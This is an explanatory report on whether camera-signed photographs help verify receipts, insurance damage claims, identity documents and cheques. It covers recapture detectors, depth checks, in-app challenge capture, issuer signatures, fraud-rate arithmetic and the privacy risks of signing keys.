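Sood and colleagues cite two older detectors with high scores. One caught 97.2% of recaptures, but on low-resolution pictures, and the other caught over 99%, but only with LCD screens under controlled conditions. Modern 4K and OLED screens leave fainter traces, and detectors often do much worse with equipment not used in their training. Liu and colleagues also complain that many detectors need training on the exact model of screen.

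### Testing the detectors on receipts

Vinogradov (2026), in *Receipt Replay OOD*, tested this weakness on receipts. He trained three detectors to recognise identity documents photographed from screens, then tried them on 497 photographs of real receipts and 804 photographs of receipts on screens. The scores below give the chance, in per cent, that a detector rates a random photograph of a screen as more suspicious than a random photograph of a real receipt, so guessing would score 50.

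| Detector | Identity documents | Receipts |
|---|---|---|
| Small network trained from scratch | 89.5 | 47.8 |
| EfficientNet, first trained on general photographs | 88.5 | 65.3 |
| Network built on DINOv2, a general-purpose vision model | 87.1 | 82.2 |

An employer who saw only the first column would probably buy the small network, which is useless on receipts. Vinogradov suspects that it learned peculiarities of its training pictures instead of the traces a screen leaves. The DINOv2 detector did far better on receipts, so a detector need not do badly on unfamiliar material. But given one genuine receipt and one recapture, it would mistake the genuine one for the recapture nearly one time in five. The test set is also small and consists mostly of black-and-white receipts from grocery stores, cafés and markets.

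Even a good detector produces a lot of false alarms when fraud is rare. Sood and colleagues list a commercial camera app, VeraSnap, as detecting more than 96% of screen recaptures while wrongly flagging 5% of genuine photographs. Take 1,000 receipts, of which 10 are forgeries photographed from a screen:

forgeries flagged = 10 × 0.96 = 9.6

genuine receipts flagged = 990 × 0.05 = 49.5

About five out of six flagged receipts are genuine. That is tolerable if a flag leads to a polite request for the paper original, but not if it leads to an accusation.

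Even a perfect screen detector would flag some genuine receipts. A taxi receipt that arrives by email has no paper original, so an employee might photograph the laptop screen. The employer should ask for the email instead.

Vinogradov left printed copies out of his test. He argues that screens all produce similar traces, whereas real identity documents are made of secure paper or plastic and printed in many ways, including inkjet, offset and laser engraving. A detector trained to distinguish a laboratory's imitation card from a photocopy of it may therefore fail on real cards.

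Das and colleagues found a comparable problem with identity cards. They tested existing models, without further training, on synthetic cards that were not in the models' training data. Even the strongest publicly available models accepted more than 25% of the fakes at settings chosen for security. The study tested forged cards in general, not recapture, but an identity check has to handle unfamiliar forgeries of both kinds.

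Park, Vilesov and colleagues (2025) showed in *Chimera* that specially prepared fakes can pass both recapture and deepfake detectors and still carry a valid camera signature.

### Measuring depth

A photograph of a television showing a car can look like a photograph of a real car, but the television screen is flat, and a camera that measures distance can detect that. Sony's cameras record depth when they take a photograph, and the company's checking service uses this data to report whether the subject was three-dimensional.

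The picture and the depth data both come from the main sensor and through the same lens, along what Sony calls a single light axis. Digital Camera World's *Real cameras can actually fight AI fakes using autofocus* ties the depth data to the autofocus system. Autofocus of the usual kind compares the view through one side of the lens with the view through the other. A point at the distance where the lens is focused appears in the same place in both views. A nearer or farther point shifts by roughly

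shift = f × b × |1/z − 1/z₀|

where f is the focal length, b is the distance between the two viewpoints inside the lens, z is the distance to the point and z₀ is the focusing distance. Suppose f is 50 mm and b is 12 mm, and the photographer focuses on a bumper 2 metres away. The car's wing mirror, 3 metres away, shifts by

50 × 12 × (1/2,000 − 1/3,000) = 0.1 mm

The shift is about 20 pixels if each sensor pixel is 0.005 mm wide. If the camera instead points squarely at a television showing the same car, the bumper and the mirror are equally far away, so neither shifts.

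Sony describes the check as highly accurate but gives no error rate. Some Sony cameras do not support it, and Stout reports that the check is inconclusive in some conditions. Ordinary C2PA software does not run the check, so an insurer needs access to Sony's service or a report from it.

Liu and colleagues give error rates for a related method on phones. Their program, Scoop, measures distance with a time-of-flight sensor, which times how long light takes to travel. Screens and prints are flat, but so are walls and floors, so Scoop also uses a neural network to estimate how deep the scene looks in the photograph. If the picture seems to show a long room but the sensor has measured a flat surface, Scoop marks that area for the viewer.

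Scoop was tested on 78 recaptures, made with three televisions, a projector and cardboard figures, and on 44 ordinary scenes. On an iPhone 14 Pro, it caught 94.81% of the recaptures. On a Samsung Galaxy S20 Plus, which has a different type of depth sensor, it caught 74.03% and wrongly flagged 17.78% of the ordinary scenes. The paper gives the iPhone's false alarm rate as 0.02%, but one false alarm in 44 scenes would be 2.3%, so the figure is probably a fraction, 0.02, and the true rate about 2%. The sensors reach about 8 metres, which is enough for a dented car but perhaps not for a storm-damaged roof.

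A forger can also deceive a separate depth sensor that uses infrared light, as Ishizue, Rampazzi and Sugawara (2026) showed in *Breaking Infrared Recapture Detection*. They then measured depth with the phone's image sensor, much as Sony seems to do, and in their tests this caught every recapture without rejecting a genuine picture. This supports Sony's choice of a single light axis, although they did not test Sony's cameras, and other researchers may yet find a way to defeat the new method.

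A depth check looks well worth having for damage claims. A claimant who uses AI to turn a scratch into a crushed door has only a flat picture of that damage to photograph, and would have to crush the door to stage it in three dimensions.

### A real receipt is flat too

The employer with a receipt gets much less from a depth check, as the same camera and formula show. Here the camera is 2 metres from the nearest part of the car and 50 centimetres from the receipts:

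| In front of the lens | Difference in shift across the subject |
|---|---|
| Real car, from bumper to mirror | 20 pixels |
| Television showing a car | 0 pixels |
| Real receipt, lying flat | 0 pixels |
| Screen showing a forged receipt | 0 pixels |
| Real receipt with an edge curling up by 5 mm | About 2 pixels |
| Printed forgery with the same curl | About 2 pixels |

An employer who rejects every flat subject will reject honest receipts, but accepting flat subjects lets through a forged receipt photographed on a screen. Creases and curls might help distinguish paper from a screen if the camera can measure them reliably, but they don't help distinguish a real receipt from a printed forgery, because both are paper.

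Comparing the measured depth with the apparent depth does not help either, because a receipt is as flat as the screen displaying it. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that Scoop cannot detect, for example, a digitally altered signed contract photographed from a screen. They left flat subjects shown on screens out of their test set, so an expense company should not expect Scoop to reach 94.81% on receipts.

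Printed forgeries raise a more basic problem, because a genuine receipt is also printed paper. If someone photographs a print of a car, a detector can look for signs that the camera was pointed at a picture instead of a car. But when the employee photographs a forged receipt, the camera is pointed at a real piece of paper, as it would be with a genuine one, so even a perfect recapture detector would correctly let the photograph through. The receipt is forged only because the restaurant never issued it, and no measurement of light or distance at the camera can establish that.

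A forged receipt's paper and printing might still differ from a real one's. Many restaurant printers darken heat-sensitive paper, while an office printer puts ink or toner on ordinary paper, and a sharp close-up might show the difference. But restaurants use many kinds of printer, so the software would have to recognise receipts from each kind. Forgers could also go back to the special paper and printers that Schneier remembers.

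Identity documents have security features that make them harder to imitate. Das and colleagues mention inks that react to ultraviolet light, raised surfaces and microprinting. An examiner with the passport in hand and the right lamp can check these, but most of them don't show up in an ordinary phone photograph. A signed photograph of a forged passport is therefore little better than an unsigned one as evidence of whether the passport is real, even if a border guard would probably have caught the forgery.

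### What recapture costs the forger

A defender of signing cameras could accept all this and reply that signatures would still make fraud slower and riskier, even if it remained possible. The forger has to print or display each fake and photograph it. The signature may also carry a reliable date, and the camera maker can revoke a misused device.

Liu and colleagues agree that staging a scene takes more effort than producing digital fakes in bulk, but they judge the effort "not prohibitive", without measuring it. If printing and photographing a receipt takes five minutes, the employee in AppZen's data who submitted 45 fakes averaging just under $50 would have needed under four hours of extra work for about $2,200, or nearly $600 an hour. The extra work is unlikely to deter someone willing to cheat at that rate. It may deter someone acting on impulse with a phone and no printer, but that person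 could still photograph another screen.

Sellers face a different calculation. Das and colleagues describe OnlyFake, an underground site that sold more than 10,000 AI-made identity documents at about $15 each before police arrested its operator. A program can produce such files with almost no labour. If every customer wanted a signed photograph, and each took five minutes, the work would come to

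10,000 × 5 minutes = 833 hours

or about 21 weeks for one person working full time. At $15 each that is still $180 an hour, so the business could survive. A convincing physical card would take longer to make than a sheet of paper, which would raise the price. The clearest gain is a limit on speed: one person with one phone could sign about 100 fakes in an eight-hour day, whereas software could submit thousands of unsigned ones. A signature requirement should therefore work best against automated floods of false claims.

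The date is easy to misread because it limits only when light reached the sensor, not when the event in the picture took place. A claimant whose bumper was repaired in spring could display an old photograph of the dent in autumn, rephotograph it, and get a signature with an autumn date. A depth check should catch this because the displayed photograph is flat. The date is useful for receipts, where it exposes careless forgers, such as one who photographs a dinner receipt the day before the dinner supposedly happened.

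Revocation is the weakest part of the reply. Someone first has to discover the forgery, and by then the employer may have paid. A sensor photographing a forged print on a table produces normal data, so Apple's confidence scores probably would not flag it. Apple would need a complaint and a way to confirm that it was justified. On a Pixel, revocation would apply only to the false receipt, not to the phone's other pictures. An employer that had recorded the keys of its own phones could at least review everything the same phone had signed.

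There is little evidence that this inconvenience would reduce fraud. The recapture studies measured whether detectors and students could recognise recaptures, not how many people would give up if they had to make one. The fraudsters in AppZen's figures seem to prefer convenient methods, but they moved quickly from templates to AI and might change tools again if their employers began to demand signatures.

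An expense company could test whether signed photographs reduce receipt fraud by requiring them from a random half of its clients' employees for a year, then auditing a sample of claims from each half. The auditors would have to ask the restaurants whether they had issued the receipts, because they would miss the best printed forgeries if they checked only the photographs.

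## What signing changes for expenses, insurance claims and identity checks

An institution that insists on signed photographs forces forgers to photograph something with a real camera. How much this helps depends on how easily they can fake the object being photographed. The table assumes the institution accepts only photographs with a trusted camera signature, and that nobody has taken over the phone's operating system.

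| Forgery route | Receipt | Damage photograph | Identity document | Cheque |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI-made file uploaded directly | Closed | Closed | Closed | Closed |
| Photograph edited after capture | Closed | Closed | Closed | Closed |
| Forged print or screen | Open | Harder, with a depth check | Open | Open |
| Real object, false story | Open: a stranger's receipt | Open: a dent made with a hammer | Open: a stolen passport | Open: a stolen cheque |
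| Old signed photograph sent again | Open, unless the date gives it away | Open, unless the date gives it away | Open, unless the date gives it away | Open, unless the date gives it away |

A photograph's signature stays valid when the file changes hands, and a signature from a Pixel or an iPhone doesn't reveal whose phone took the photograph. Someone could therefore buy a signed photograph of a stranger's dented bumper and submit it with their own insurance claim.

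### Receipts

Signing stops the two quickest ways to claim 184 euros for an 84-euro dinner, which are editing a photograph of the receipt and generating one with AI. An employee can still print a fake receipt and photograph it. Two colleagues who shared the dinner can also each photograph the same receipt and claim the full amount. Both photographs are genuine and their hashes differ, so the expense system has to compare the date, amount and receipt number to find the duplicate.

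Company card records are often a better check on expenses than signed photographs. If an employee pays a restaurant 84 euros by card and submits a convincing photograph of a receipt for 184, the card company's record will show the real amount. The record doesn't show what the employee ate or who the guest was, and there is no card record when people pay in cash.

### Damage photographs

Signing helps most with damage claims, provided that a depth check catches photographs of screens. A claimant can still deliberately damage a car or photograph a dent that was there before the policy began. An insurer could identify old dents by asking for signed photographs of the car on the day the cover starts.

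Many frauds with damage photographs involve no forgery. *The rising challenge of digital media fraud*, by Verisk, which sells data and software to insurers, describes a staged Segway accident in which six insurers received the same damage photographs within a month. The photographs all came from a Reddit post. In another case, claimants in several US states submitted identical photographs of home dialysis equipment supposedly damaged by fire.

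Appraisers, as well as customers, can submit fraudulent photographs. Verisk's *Breaking down digital media fraud for claims in the AI era* describes an appraiser who submitted 170 duplicate photographs over two years, on claims for which the insurer paid more than $1 million. A signed capture date would have made this harder, because the older photographs would have shown dates from before the later accidents. But an insurer can find exact duplicates without signatures by keeping the hash of every photograph it receives.

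Insurers and warranty companies have started to use authenticated photographs, mostly by having customers take them through a specialist firm's system. One such firm, Truepic, sends customers a link by text message or email, tells them what to photograph, and warns the insurer if a picture seems to come from a screen or a printout. Adjusters can now order these inspections in Verisk's claims software, and Truepic (2026) announced a similar arrangement for Canadian insurers in September.

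Truepic seals each picture cryptographically before it enters the claim file. The seal protects the picture from later tampering, including by the insurer's own staff, which was Friedman's original worry. It is as strong as a signature from the camera only if the key is in the phone's secure hardware and the picture is sealed as it is taken.

The published results are about speed. OtterBox, a phone case maker, uses Truepic for warranty claims. Coverager's *OtterBox adopts Truepic for warranty claims* reports that customers take under 60 seconds on average to submit their pictures, and that verified claims can go ahead without anyone looking at the photographs. Truepic (2026) reports more than 100,000 claims in less than four months. These figures show that ordinary customers will accept the procedure, but not how many false claims it stopped.

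The insurer AXA uses a competing product, MomentProof, which certifies pictures and recordings at capture. In a February 2026 press release carried by TechRound, MomentProof credits the product with "significantly reducing fraud risk". That is the seller's claim, and an insurer deciding whether to buy the product would need the fraud rates from before and after AXA adopted it.

### Identity documents and cheques

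Signing prevents applicants from uploading an AI-made picture of an identity card, as OnlyFake's customers did. They could still photograph the picture on a screen or printed on plastic, or use a stolen document. Developers quoted by InfoQ questioned whether identity checks are a suitable use for Apple's Reference Image. Their doubt seems justified, because the verifier needs to know whether a state issued the document and whether it belongs to the applicant, and a signature from the applicant's camera doesn't establish either.

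Edited photographs are only one kind of cheque fraud. A thief can steal a genuine cheque from the post, remove the payee's name with a solvent and write in another. The camera then signs an unedited photograph of an altered cheque. A customer can also photograph the same cheque for two banks, and both photographs will be genuine.

The bank that pays a cheque has better information than any camera can provide. Many American banks offer businesses a service called positive pay, in which the business sends its bank the number and amount of every cheque it writes. If a cheque written for $840 arrives as $8,400, the amounts don't match and the bank asks the business before paying. Some versions also compare the payee's name.

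There seems to be no well-known case of an employer, identity checker or bank requiring hardware-signed photographs of these documents, and so no results to compare with the insurers'.

### Capture inside the insurer's own app

An insurer can prevent the reuse of old files by having the customer take the picture in its own app, in response to a fresh random challenge, as in Android's attestation. The procedure could run like this:

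1. The customer opens a claim. The insurer's server picks a random number n of 128 bits, stores it with the claim number and sends it to the app.
2. The app opens the camera directly and offers no way to choose a picture from the gallery.
3. The phone's secure hardware signs the photograph together with the challenge:

s = Sign(app's private key, H(n, claim number, H(photo)))

4. The app sends the photograph, the signature and an attestation of the key.
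5. The server checks the signature and the attestation, confirms that it issued n for this claim within the last ten minutes, and marks n as used.

If the customer sends an old signed photograph, the check fails because the signature covers a different number from the one the insurer chose. The check also fails if six people send the same photograph to six insurers, because each insurer has chosen its own number. An ordinary camera signature does not link the photograph to a particular claim.

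A fake camera is a program that the device treats as a camera, but which supplies a stored file to any app that requests a picture. Setting one up on a laptop takes a few clicks. On a phone, the forger has to modify the operating system or run the app in an emulator, a program that imitates a phone. The attestation exposes an emulator or a phone that started with modified software. It does not expose a phone that was taken over after start-up, which is the weakness Buchanan demonstrated on Android.

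Some services run in the phone's web browser so that customers don't have to install anything. Ventavid, which sells such a service to insurers, describes a session in which the web page opens the camera and the server labels each file as recorded in the session or chosen from the gallery. This stops casual reuse of existing files, but a web page normally cannot get a hardware attestation for the phone, and the browser accepts any camera the operating system offers. A fake camera is therefore a more serious threat in a browser than in an app.

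The challenge proves that the app made the picture recently. It does not prove that the dent is recent, or that the lens was pointing at a car and not at a picture of one. The insurer can add a second challenge that the customer has to carry out in front of the lens, such as moving the phone in three random directions while it records. With four possible directions for each move, there are

4 × 4 × 4 = 64

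sequences, and a recording made in advance would match only one of them. Software that can redraw a damaged car live from any angle would defeat this test, so a depth check is still useful.

People can reuse objects as well as files. Truepic describes a Canadian parts manufacturer that made 29 fraudulent warranty claims, worth $350,000, in three years by repeatedly submitting pictures of the same turbochargers and wheel rims. Slight changes in angle or timestamp often disguise such repeats. If the manufacturer had taken a new photograph of the same turbocharger for every claim, each picture would have passed the challenge. To catch the reuse, the warranty company would have had to ask for the serial number in the picture, or for the broken part itself.

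A large practical advantage of in-app capture is that it doesn't depend on the camera maker. Most recent phones can create a key in secure hardware and attest to it, so the insurer doesn't have to wait for customers to buy a phone with a signing camera, such as the Pixel 10. The main drawback is timing, because someone whose kitchen floods will photograph the water and then mop it up, perhaps days before the insurer sends a link. A sensible insurer would also accept those earlier photographs, signed or not, and use the in-app session to record the remaining damage.

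Apple's Reference Image does not fit this procedure well. Apple (2026) announced interfaces that let other apps display reference images, but none for taking them, so an insurer apparently can't add its own number to what the sensor signs. It could check the time instead. Suppose the insurer asks for a photograph at 14:00 and accepts only reference images whose earliest possible capture time is later than that. If the phone's last time token from Apple dates from 13:52, the insurer would reject a photograph taken at 14:03, and the customer would have to wait for the next token and try again. This check would exclude old photographs, but the customer could still send the new one to several insurers. It also wouldn't establish where the photograph was taken because, as Gregory points out, Reference Image does not rely on location data.

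### When the issuer signs the document

Someone verifying a passport or bank statement usually cares about its contents, not a photograph of the document. The issuer can sign those contents itself.

Passports already work this way in most countries. A chip in the cover stores the holder's details and portrait, and the issuing state has signed their hashes:

s = Sign(state's private key, H(H(details), H(portrait)))

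The applicant holds the passport against a phone, which reads the chip by short-range radio. The verifier then uses the issuing state's public key to check the signature on the chip's data. Changing the name or portrait in that data invalidates the signature, however well the forger prints the document. Copying all the data to another chip would preserve the signature, so many passports also contain a private key that never leaves the chip. The phone sends the chip a random challenge, which a copy cannot answer without that key.

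The chip does not prove that the passport belongs to the applicant. To check that, the verifier compares the signed portrait with a new picture of the applicant's face, but a fraudster could use a fake camera to feed in an AI-made face. An online identity check therefore needs both the state's signature to authenticate the document and secure capture to authenticate the new picture.

A mobile driving licence is a signed record in an app on the phone. The issuing authority signs a list of hashes, one for each item in the record, so the holder can reveal a date of birth without revealing the address, as with a redactable signature. The phone also uses its own private key to answer the verifier's challenge, so a copy of the record on another phone fails this check.

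A bank can digitally sign a PDF statement. If an employee then changes a payment from 84 to 184 euros, the signature fails, and printing the altered statement can't restore it. The signature also fails if the employee blacks out a private payment, as a camera's signature would. The verifier also has to check that the certificate belongs to the bank.

An electronic invoice goes from the supplier's computer to the customer's as structured data, so no employee handles a picture of it. The supplier can sign it, or a trusted platform can carry it. Since 2019 Italy has required most domestic invoices to pass through a platform that the tax authorities run. A supplier can still send an electronic invoice for work it never did.

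Restaurants can also sign their receipts. Austria has required most cash registers to do this since 2017 to combat tax evasion, and the signature is usually printed in a square barcode with the date and the amounts. The signature covers this data rather than the pixels of a photo, so it survives creases, cropping and a messaging app's compression as long as software can read the barcode. An employee who prints a forged receipt for 184 euros cannot produce a valid code for it. The employee could still copy the code from a stranger's genuine receipt, but that code would contain the stranger's date and amounts, and an expense system would detect it if two people submitted the same code.

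| | Camera signature | Capture in the verifier's app | Issuer's signature |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it proves | A genuine device made this file | A genuine app made this file for this claim, just now | The issuer approved these contents |
| Forged print of a receipt | Passes | Passes, unless a detector catches it | Fails |
| Someone else's genuine document | Passes | Passes | Passes, unless the verifier also checks the person |
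| Works for a dented bumper | Yes | Yes | No, because a dent has no issuer |
| Who has to change | Phone and camera makers, and their customers | The verifier, which needs an app | Every issuer, and the verifiers' software |

For receipts, statements and identity documents, the issuer's signature is clearly better evidence than a signed photograph, but it is harder to introduce widely. One phone maker can bring signing to millions of people with a single new model, whereas an employer can't make the thousands of restaurants where its staff might eat sign their receipts. Issuer signatures have spread furthest where the state required them or issued the documents itself. Employers will have to combine photographs with card records until more tills sign receipts, and insurers will need signed photographs indefinitely.

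### Which phones and cameras sign now

In December 2026, a customer who wants to send a signed photograph has few options:

| Product | When it signs | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Google Pixel 10 | Every JPEG from the Pixel Camera app, by default | Pictures from other camera apps need their own arrangements |
| iPhone 18 Pro and Pro Max | Only in Reference mode, which the owner has to choose | Main camera only, and not in every country |
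| Ten Sony cameras | After the owner installs a paid licence | Individuals can use it only for still pictures |
| Nikon Z6III | Not at present | Nikon suspended the service in September 2025 |

Leica also sells cameras that follow the C2PA standard. Sony supports signing for both JPEG and its own raw format.

Apple's feature has the largest gaps in availability. Apple says it isn't offered in China because of regulatory requirements, and as of 13 October 2026 the company still blocked people from taking reference images in the European Union. An employee in Vienna with an iPhone 18 Pro therefore can't photograph the 84-euro receipt in Reference mode, though a colleague visiting from New York could presumably send a reference image taken at home. The phone also starts at $1,199, which is a lot to expect someone to spend to claim for a cracked windscreen.

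Signing by default also helps with insurance claims, because a Pixel owner may already have some signed photographs of the car from before the accident.

### An example with 10,000 claims

Suppose an insurer receives 10,000 claims with photographs, of which 200 are fraudulent and 9,800 honest. If 40% of the honest claimants and 5% of the fraudsters send signed photographs, the unsigned claims are

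honest: 9,800 × 0.60 = 5,880

fraudulent: 200 × 0.95 = 190

and the share of fraud among them is

190 / (5,880 + 190) = 3.1%

The table repeats the calculation for a future in which 95% of honest claimants sign their photographs, and for one in which half of the 200 fraudsters respond by photographing their forgeries with a signing camera.

| | 40% of honest claimants and 5% of fraudsters sign | 95% and 5% | 95% and 50% |
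|---|---|---|---|
| Signed, honest | 3,920 | 9,310 | 9,310 |
| Signed, fraudulent | 10 | 10 | 100 |
| Fraud among signed claims | 0.25% | 0.11% | 1.1% |
| Unsigned, honest | 5,880 | 490 | 490 |
| Unsigned, fraudulent | 190 | 190 | 100 |
| Fraud among unsigned claims | 3.1% | 27.9% | 16.9% |

An insurer that refused every unsigned claim at 40% use would turn away 31 honest customers for each fraudster. At 95% use, it would turn away 490 honest customers to stop 190 fraudsters. A missing signature at that level is a good reason to ask for more evidence, but nearly three out of four unsigned claims would be genuine. Refusing them all would also pressure people who would rather not sign into doing so.

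Refusal also has legal risks. Debevoise says that many property policies let the insurer cancel the cover entirely if the customer intentionally misrepresents something important. The insurer may have to prove intent, and if it gets this wrong, it may face a bad faith claim and questions from the regulator. A missing signature doesn't prove intent, because the customer may own an older phone.

For automatic approval, the signed claims matter. If a manual check costs 20 euros and always finds the fraud, it is worth making when

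chance of fraud × amount of the claim > 20 euros

Without signatures, the chance that a claim is fraudulent is 2%, so the insurer should check claims above 1,000 euros. If 95% of honest claimants sign their photographs and few fraudsters do, the limit for signed claims rises to about 18,600 euros. Once half the fraudsters use recapture, the limit falls to about 1,900 euros. Signing would still be useful, but an insurer that never updated its first-year limit would pay many false claims.

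Even a limit of 1,900 is too high if fraudsters know it, because they will keep their claims just below it, as some employees seem to do with expenses. The insurer should therefore check a random sample of the signed claims under the limit. The sample would also show whether recapture was becoming more common, which the insurer could not learn from the signatures.

A signed photograph suggests that a claim is honest only if honest claimants sign at a higher rate than fraudsters, and in the first years they may not. If 200 of 10,000 claims are fraudulent, and 3% of honest claimants have a suitable phone while 5% of fraudsters have bought one for the purpose, the signed claims will be 294 honest and 10 fraudulent. The fraud rate would then be 3.3% among signed claims, compared with 2% among all claims. An insurer that began by approving every signed claim automatically would be favouring a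 group with more fraud than average.

### The implied truth effect

Labels also change how people judge unlabelled pictures. Lynch and Hanna cite research showing that if only AI-made pictures carry a label, people wrongly believe that unlabelled ones are not AI-made. This is called the implied truth effect, a term from work in which warnings on some false news headlines made readers more inclined to believe the rest.

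A claims handler should trust a picture a little more after finding no AI label on it, but should not assume it is genuine. Suppose 200 of 10,000 claims are fraudulent, all 200 contain AI pictures, and labels from the image generators identify 120 of them. Among the 9,880 unlabelled claims, 80 are fraudulent, so the fraud rate in this group is 0.8%, compared with 2% overall. Those 80 fraudsters removed the label or used a generator without one, so they are probably more determined than the other 120.

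Google wants to sort media by whether they come with verifiable proof of how they were made, instead of into "AI" and "not AI", so the Pixel signs ordinary photographs as well as AI edits. This division is sounder because a forger can remove an AI label but can't easily add a camera's signature.

Once people are used to signed photographs, however, they may assume that an unsigned one is fake. Some may already be too suspicious. In *Woodgate & Clark's Durkin worries as genuine claim footage is being chalked off as AI*, O'Hanlon (2026) reports that the director of investigation at a British firm of loss adjusters is worried about genuine footage being dismissed as AI-generated. Signatures could help honest customers who have them and make it harder for those who don't to be believed, at least while most phones cannot sign photographs.

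The wording on the claims handler's screen could make handlers less likely to treat an unsigned photo as fake or a signed one as proof of the claim. "No signature: this tells you little about the picture" is less likely to mislead than a red cross, and "Taken with a camera; contents not checked" is better than a green tick. An insurer could test such messages by having its staff assess a few hundred old claims whose outcomes it already knows.

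## What a signed photograph reveals about the person who took it

A customer who signs a photograph to satisfy an insurer may also reveal which phone took it, when it was taken, and which other pictures came from the same phone. How much the photograph reveals depends on the signing scheme and on who examines it.

### Three observers

The public sees only the files that people publish. A verifier, such as an insurer or employer, usually also knows the name of the person who sent it the file. The issuer or maker may never see the picture, but it deals directly with the phone when certifying keys or developing negatives. Two of these parties can also combine what they know, for instance if a court orders a phone maker to help an employer find the source of a leak.

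The employee who claims 84 euros for dinner uploads the receipt through a company account, so hiding their name from the employer would be pointless. But the employee can reasonably expect that the employer will not be able to use the receipt to find their other photographs. Someone who photographs police officers beating a prisoner may want to hide their identity from everyone, including the phone's maker, because a government could demand its records.

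For both people, the main risk is linkability, the ability to tell that two photographs came from the same device or person. A researcher could measure this by showing an observer many pairs of signed photographs, half of them taken on the same phone and half on different phones, and asking which pairs came from the same phone. If the observer does no better than chance, the signatures are unlinkable for that observer, though the phone's maker may still be able to link the photographs easily.

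### How a reused key gives someone away

Suppose the employee's phone signs every photograph with the same key. In October the employee sends in the dinner receipt. In November they photograph a blocked fire exit in the company's warehouse and post the picture anonymously. The certificates in the two files contain the same public key:

receipt, sent under the employee's name: public key k

fire exit, posted anonymously: public key k

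The employer searches its expense records for k and immediately finds the employee's name, without breaking any cryptography. Lynch and Hanna warn that the public can also identify the employee if the employee has ever posted a signed photograph under their real name.

An employee is just as exposed if they post the photograph of the fire exit first and claim for dinner three years later. If they have posted 40 anonymous pictures, one careless upload links their name to all 40.

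A company that issues its own phones and records their public keys can look up the key of any signed picture in its list, without needing a receipt to compare. The list is useful against expense fraud, but it also lets the company identify an employee who photographs the fire exit with a company phone.

Apple criticises C2PA systems for tying a picture to the public identity of a device or person. The criticism is fair for a camera that keeps one certificate for years, but not for the Pixel.

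Even with an unlinkable signature, a photograph can contain other traces of who took it. The file may contain the location, and an exact time lets an employer check who was in the warehouse then. Every sensor also has slight, permanent differences between its pixels. With enough pictures from one phone, a forensic analyst can often use these differences to tell whether the same phone took another picture, signed or not.

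### What Google could know

The Pixel uses each key and certificate for only one photograph, so the photographs of the receipt and the fire exit have different public keys. Lynch and Hanna say it is "cryptographically impossible" to link pictures by their keys, which is true for the public and the employer. They go further and tell Pixel owners that Google cannot link their pictures either.

In a March 2026 comparison, Paquin notes that a certification authority can always recognise a certificate it has issued. One-use certificates therefore protect a photographer's privacy from verifiers but not from the authority. C2PA's core signature allows only certificates that their issuer can recognise.

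Both statements can be true if Google could link the pictures but keeps no records that would let it. Google's authority handles every certificate request. The phone presumably sends evidence signed with the same attestation key for up to 14 days, so the server could group the requests while it processes them. Google's protections therefore have different foundations:

| Protection | Whom it stops | What it depends on |
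|---|---|---|
| A new key for every photograph | The public and verifiers | Cryptography |
| No user account in the certificate request | Google, from learning a name directly | The design of the system |
| No logs of network addresses or similar data | Google, from tracing a certificate afterwards | Google's policy |

A policy of not logging can still be strong protection. If a government asks in December who took a picture in November, Google cannot hand over a log it never made. But the government could order Google to start logging, which would expose certificates issued from then on. Outsiders also cannot directly confirm that no log exists.

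If an authority issued a phone's reserve of 50 certificates with consecutive serial numbers and the same start time to the second, anyone could also tell that they belonged to the same phone. The authority can prevent this by using random serial numbers and rounding the start times.

### What Apple could know

Every finished reference image carries the same signature from Apple, so neither an employer nor the public can use the signature to tell one iPhone from another. Schneier (2026), in *Apple's Verified Photography System*, writes that the system can verify that several images came from the same iPhone. But as one of his readers pointed out, Apple promises in its paper that at least outside observers cannot do this.

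Apple can probably learn more from a signed photograph than the public can. According to a passage Schneier quotes from Apple's paper, the revocation service keeps a private record of each photograph's identifier and the sensor that took it. Apple says the service never has access to the image data, but the record still seems to let Apple link photographs taken by the same sensor, just as a reused key would let everyone do. Because Apple also has the factory records and often sells the phone, it could presumably trace a picture to a sensor, then to a phone and then to a customer, and a court might order it to do so.

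For time requests, Apple uses Oblivious HTTP, which splits what a server normally learns between two parties. The phone encrypts its request so that only the timestamp service can read it, and sends it through a relay:

phone to relay: network address, Enc(request)

relay to timestamp service: Enc(request)

The relay receives the phone's network address but cannot read the request, which it forwards to the timestamp service without the address. Linking the address to the request would require records from both the relay and the service, so the protection depends on how well the two are kept separate. The relay has no effect on the revocation record.

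The time window could itself give something away. If two people photograph a demonstration at the same moment with different iPhones, and their phones request time tokens at unrelated moments about every 15 minutes, the chance that the latest tokens date from the same second is

1 / (15 × 60) = 1 in 900

Two pictures taken a minute apart on one phone will usually contain the same token. If Apple published the lower bound on each picture's time with one-second precision, two matching bounds would suggest that both pictures came from one phone. Rounding the published times to ten minutes would make a match much weaker evidence.

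The digital negative reveals more than the finished picture. A reader of Schneier's blog quotes a warning from Apple's support pages that a Reference mode photograph shared before development may include the phone's serial number and the full frame, even if the photographer zoomed in. According to 9to5Mac's *Apple is working on a way to authenticate that a photo came*, the file can include similar data when the owner shares "All Photos Data" or copies undeveloped pictures to a computer with their provenance. An employee who zooms in on a receipt to keep a hospital letter out of the picture could therefore send both. It is safer to develop the negative first and send only the finished picture.

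### Hiding from the issuer as well

Paquin describes several people whom even the issuer of their credential must not be able to trace. One is a whistleblower who signs recordings with a credential issued by their employer. Another is a photographer whose news agency does not want to be able to identify her, because a court could then force it to do so.

One solution is BBS, a type of signature that the IETF, an internet standards body, is working to standardise. The issuer signs a list of facts once, such as "genuine camera, employed by this agency". For each photograph, the camera reveals only a disguised version of that signature, along with a zero-knowledge proof that the original is valid.

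The disguise comes from a fresh random power. Suppose the signature contains a value A, and all calculations keep only the remainder after dividing by 23. If A is 4, the camera might use the power 3 for one picture and 7 for the next:

4³ = 64, remainder 18

4⁷ = 16,384, remainder 8

An issuer who sees 18 cannot tell which camera produced it, because any camera could produce any value with the right power. A camera whose A is 9, for example, would also get 18 by using the power 10. Real BBS signatures use points on elliptic curves and have more parts, but they hide the signature in the same way. The proof also covers the photograph's hash, so nobody can reuse the proof for another picture. The camera can reveal only some facts, such as the agency but not the department.

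A quantum computer could forge BBS signatures, as it could today's elliptic-curve signatures, but it could not undo the anonymity of old photographs, because the disguised values do not contain the information needed to identify the camera. This is valuable for a witness who may be in danger for decades.

Paquin's other solution leaves the camera unchanged. The phone signs in the ordinary way, and afterwards a computer replaces the certificate and signature with a zero-knowledge proof that

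there are a certificate c and a signature s such that

c is valid and comes from a trusted issuer, and Verify(public key in c, H(claim), s) = true

A newspaper could publish a confidential source's video with a proof that a trusted device signed it. Readers could check the proof without seeing anything that identifies the device. The proof can name the issuer or show only that the issuer belongs to a trusted group. The newspaper would still have the original file, though, so the source is safer making the proof before sending anything.

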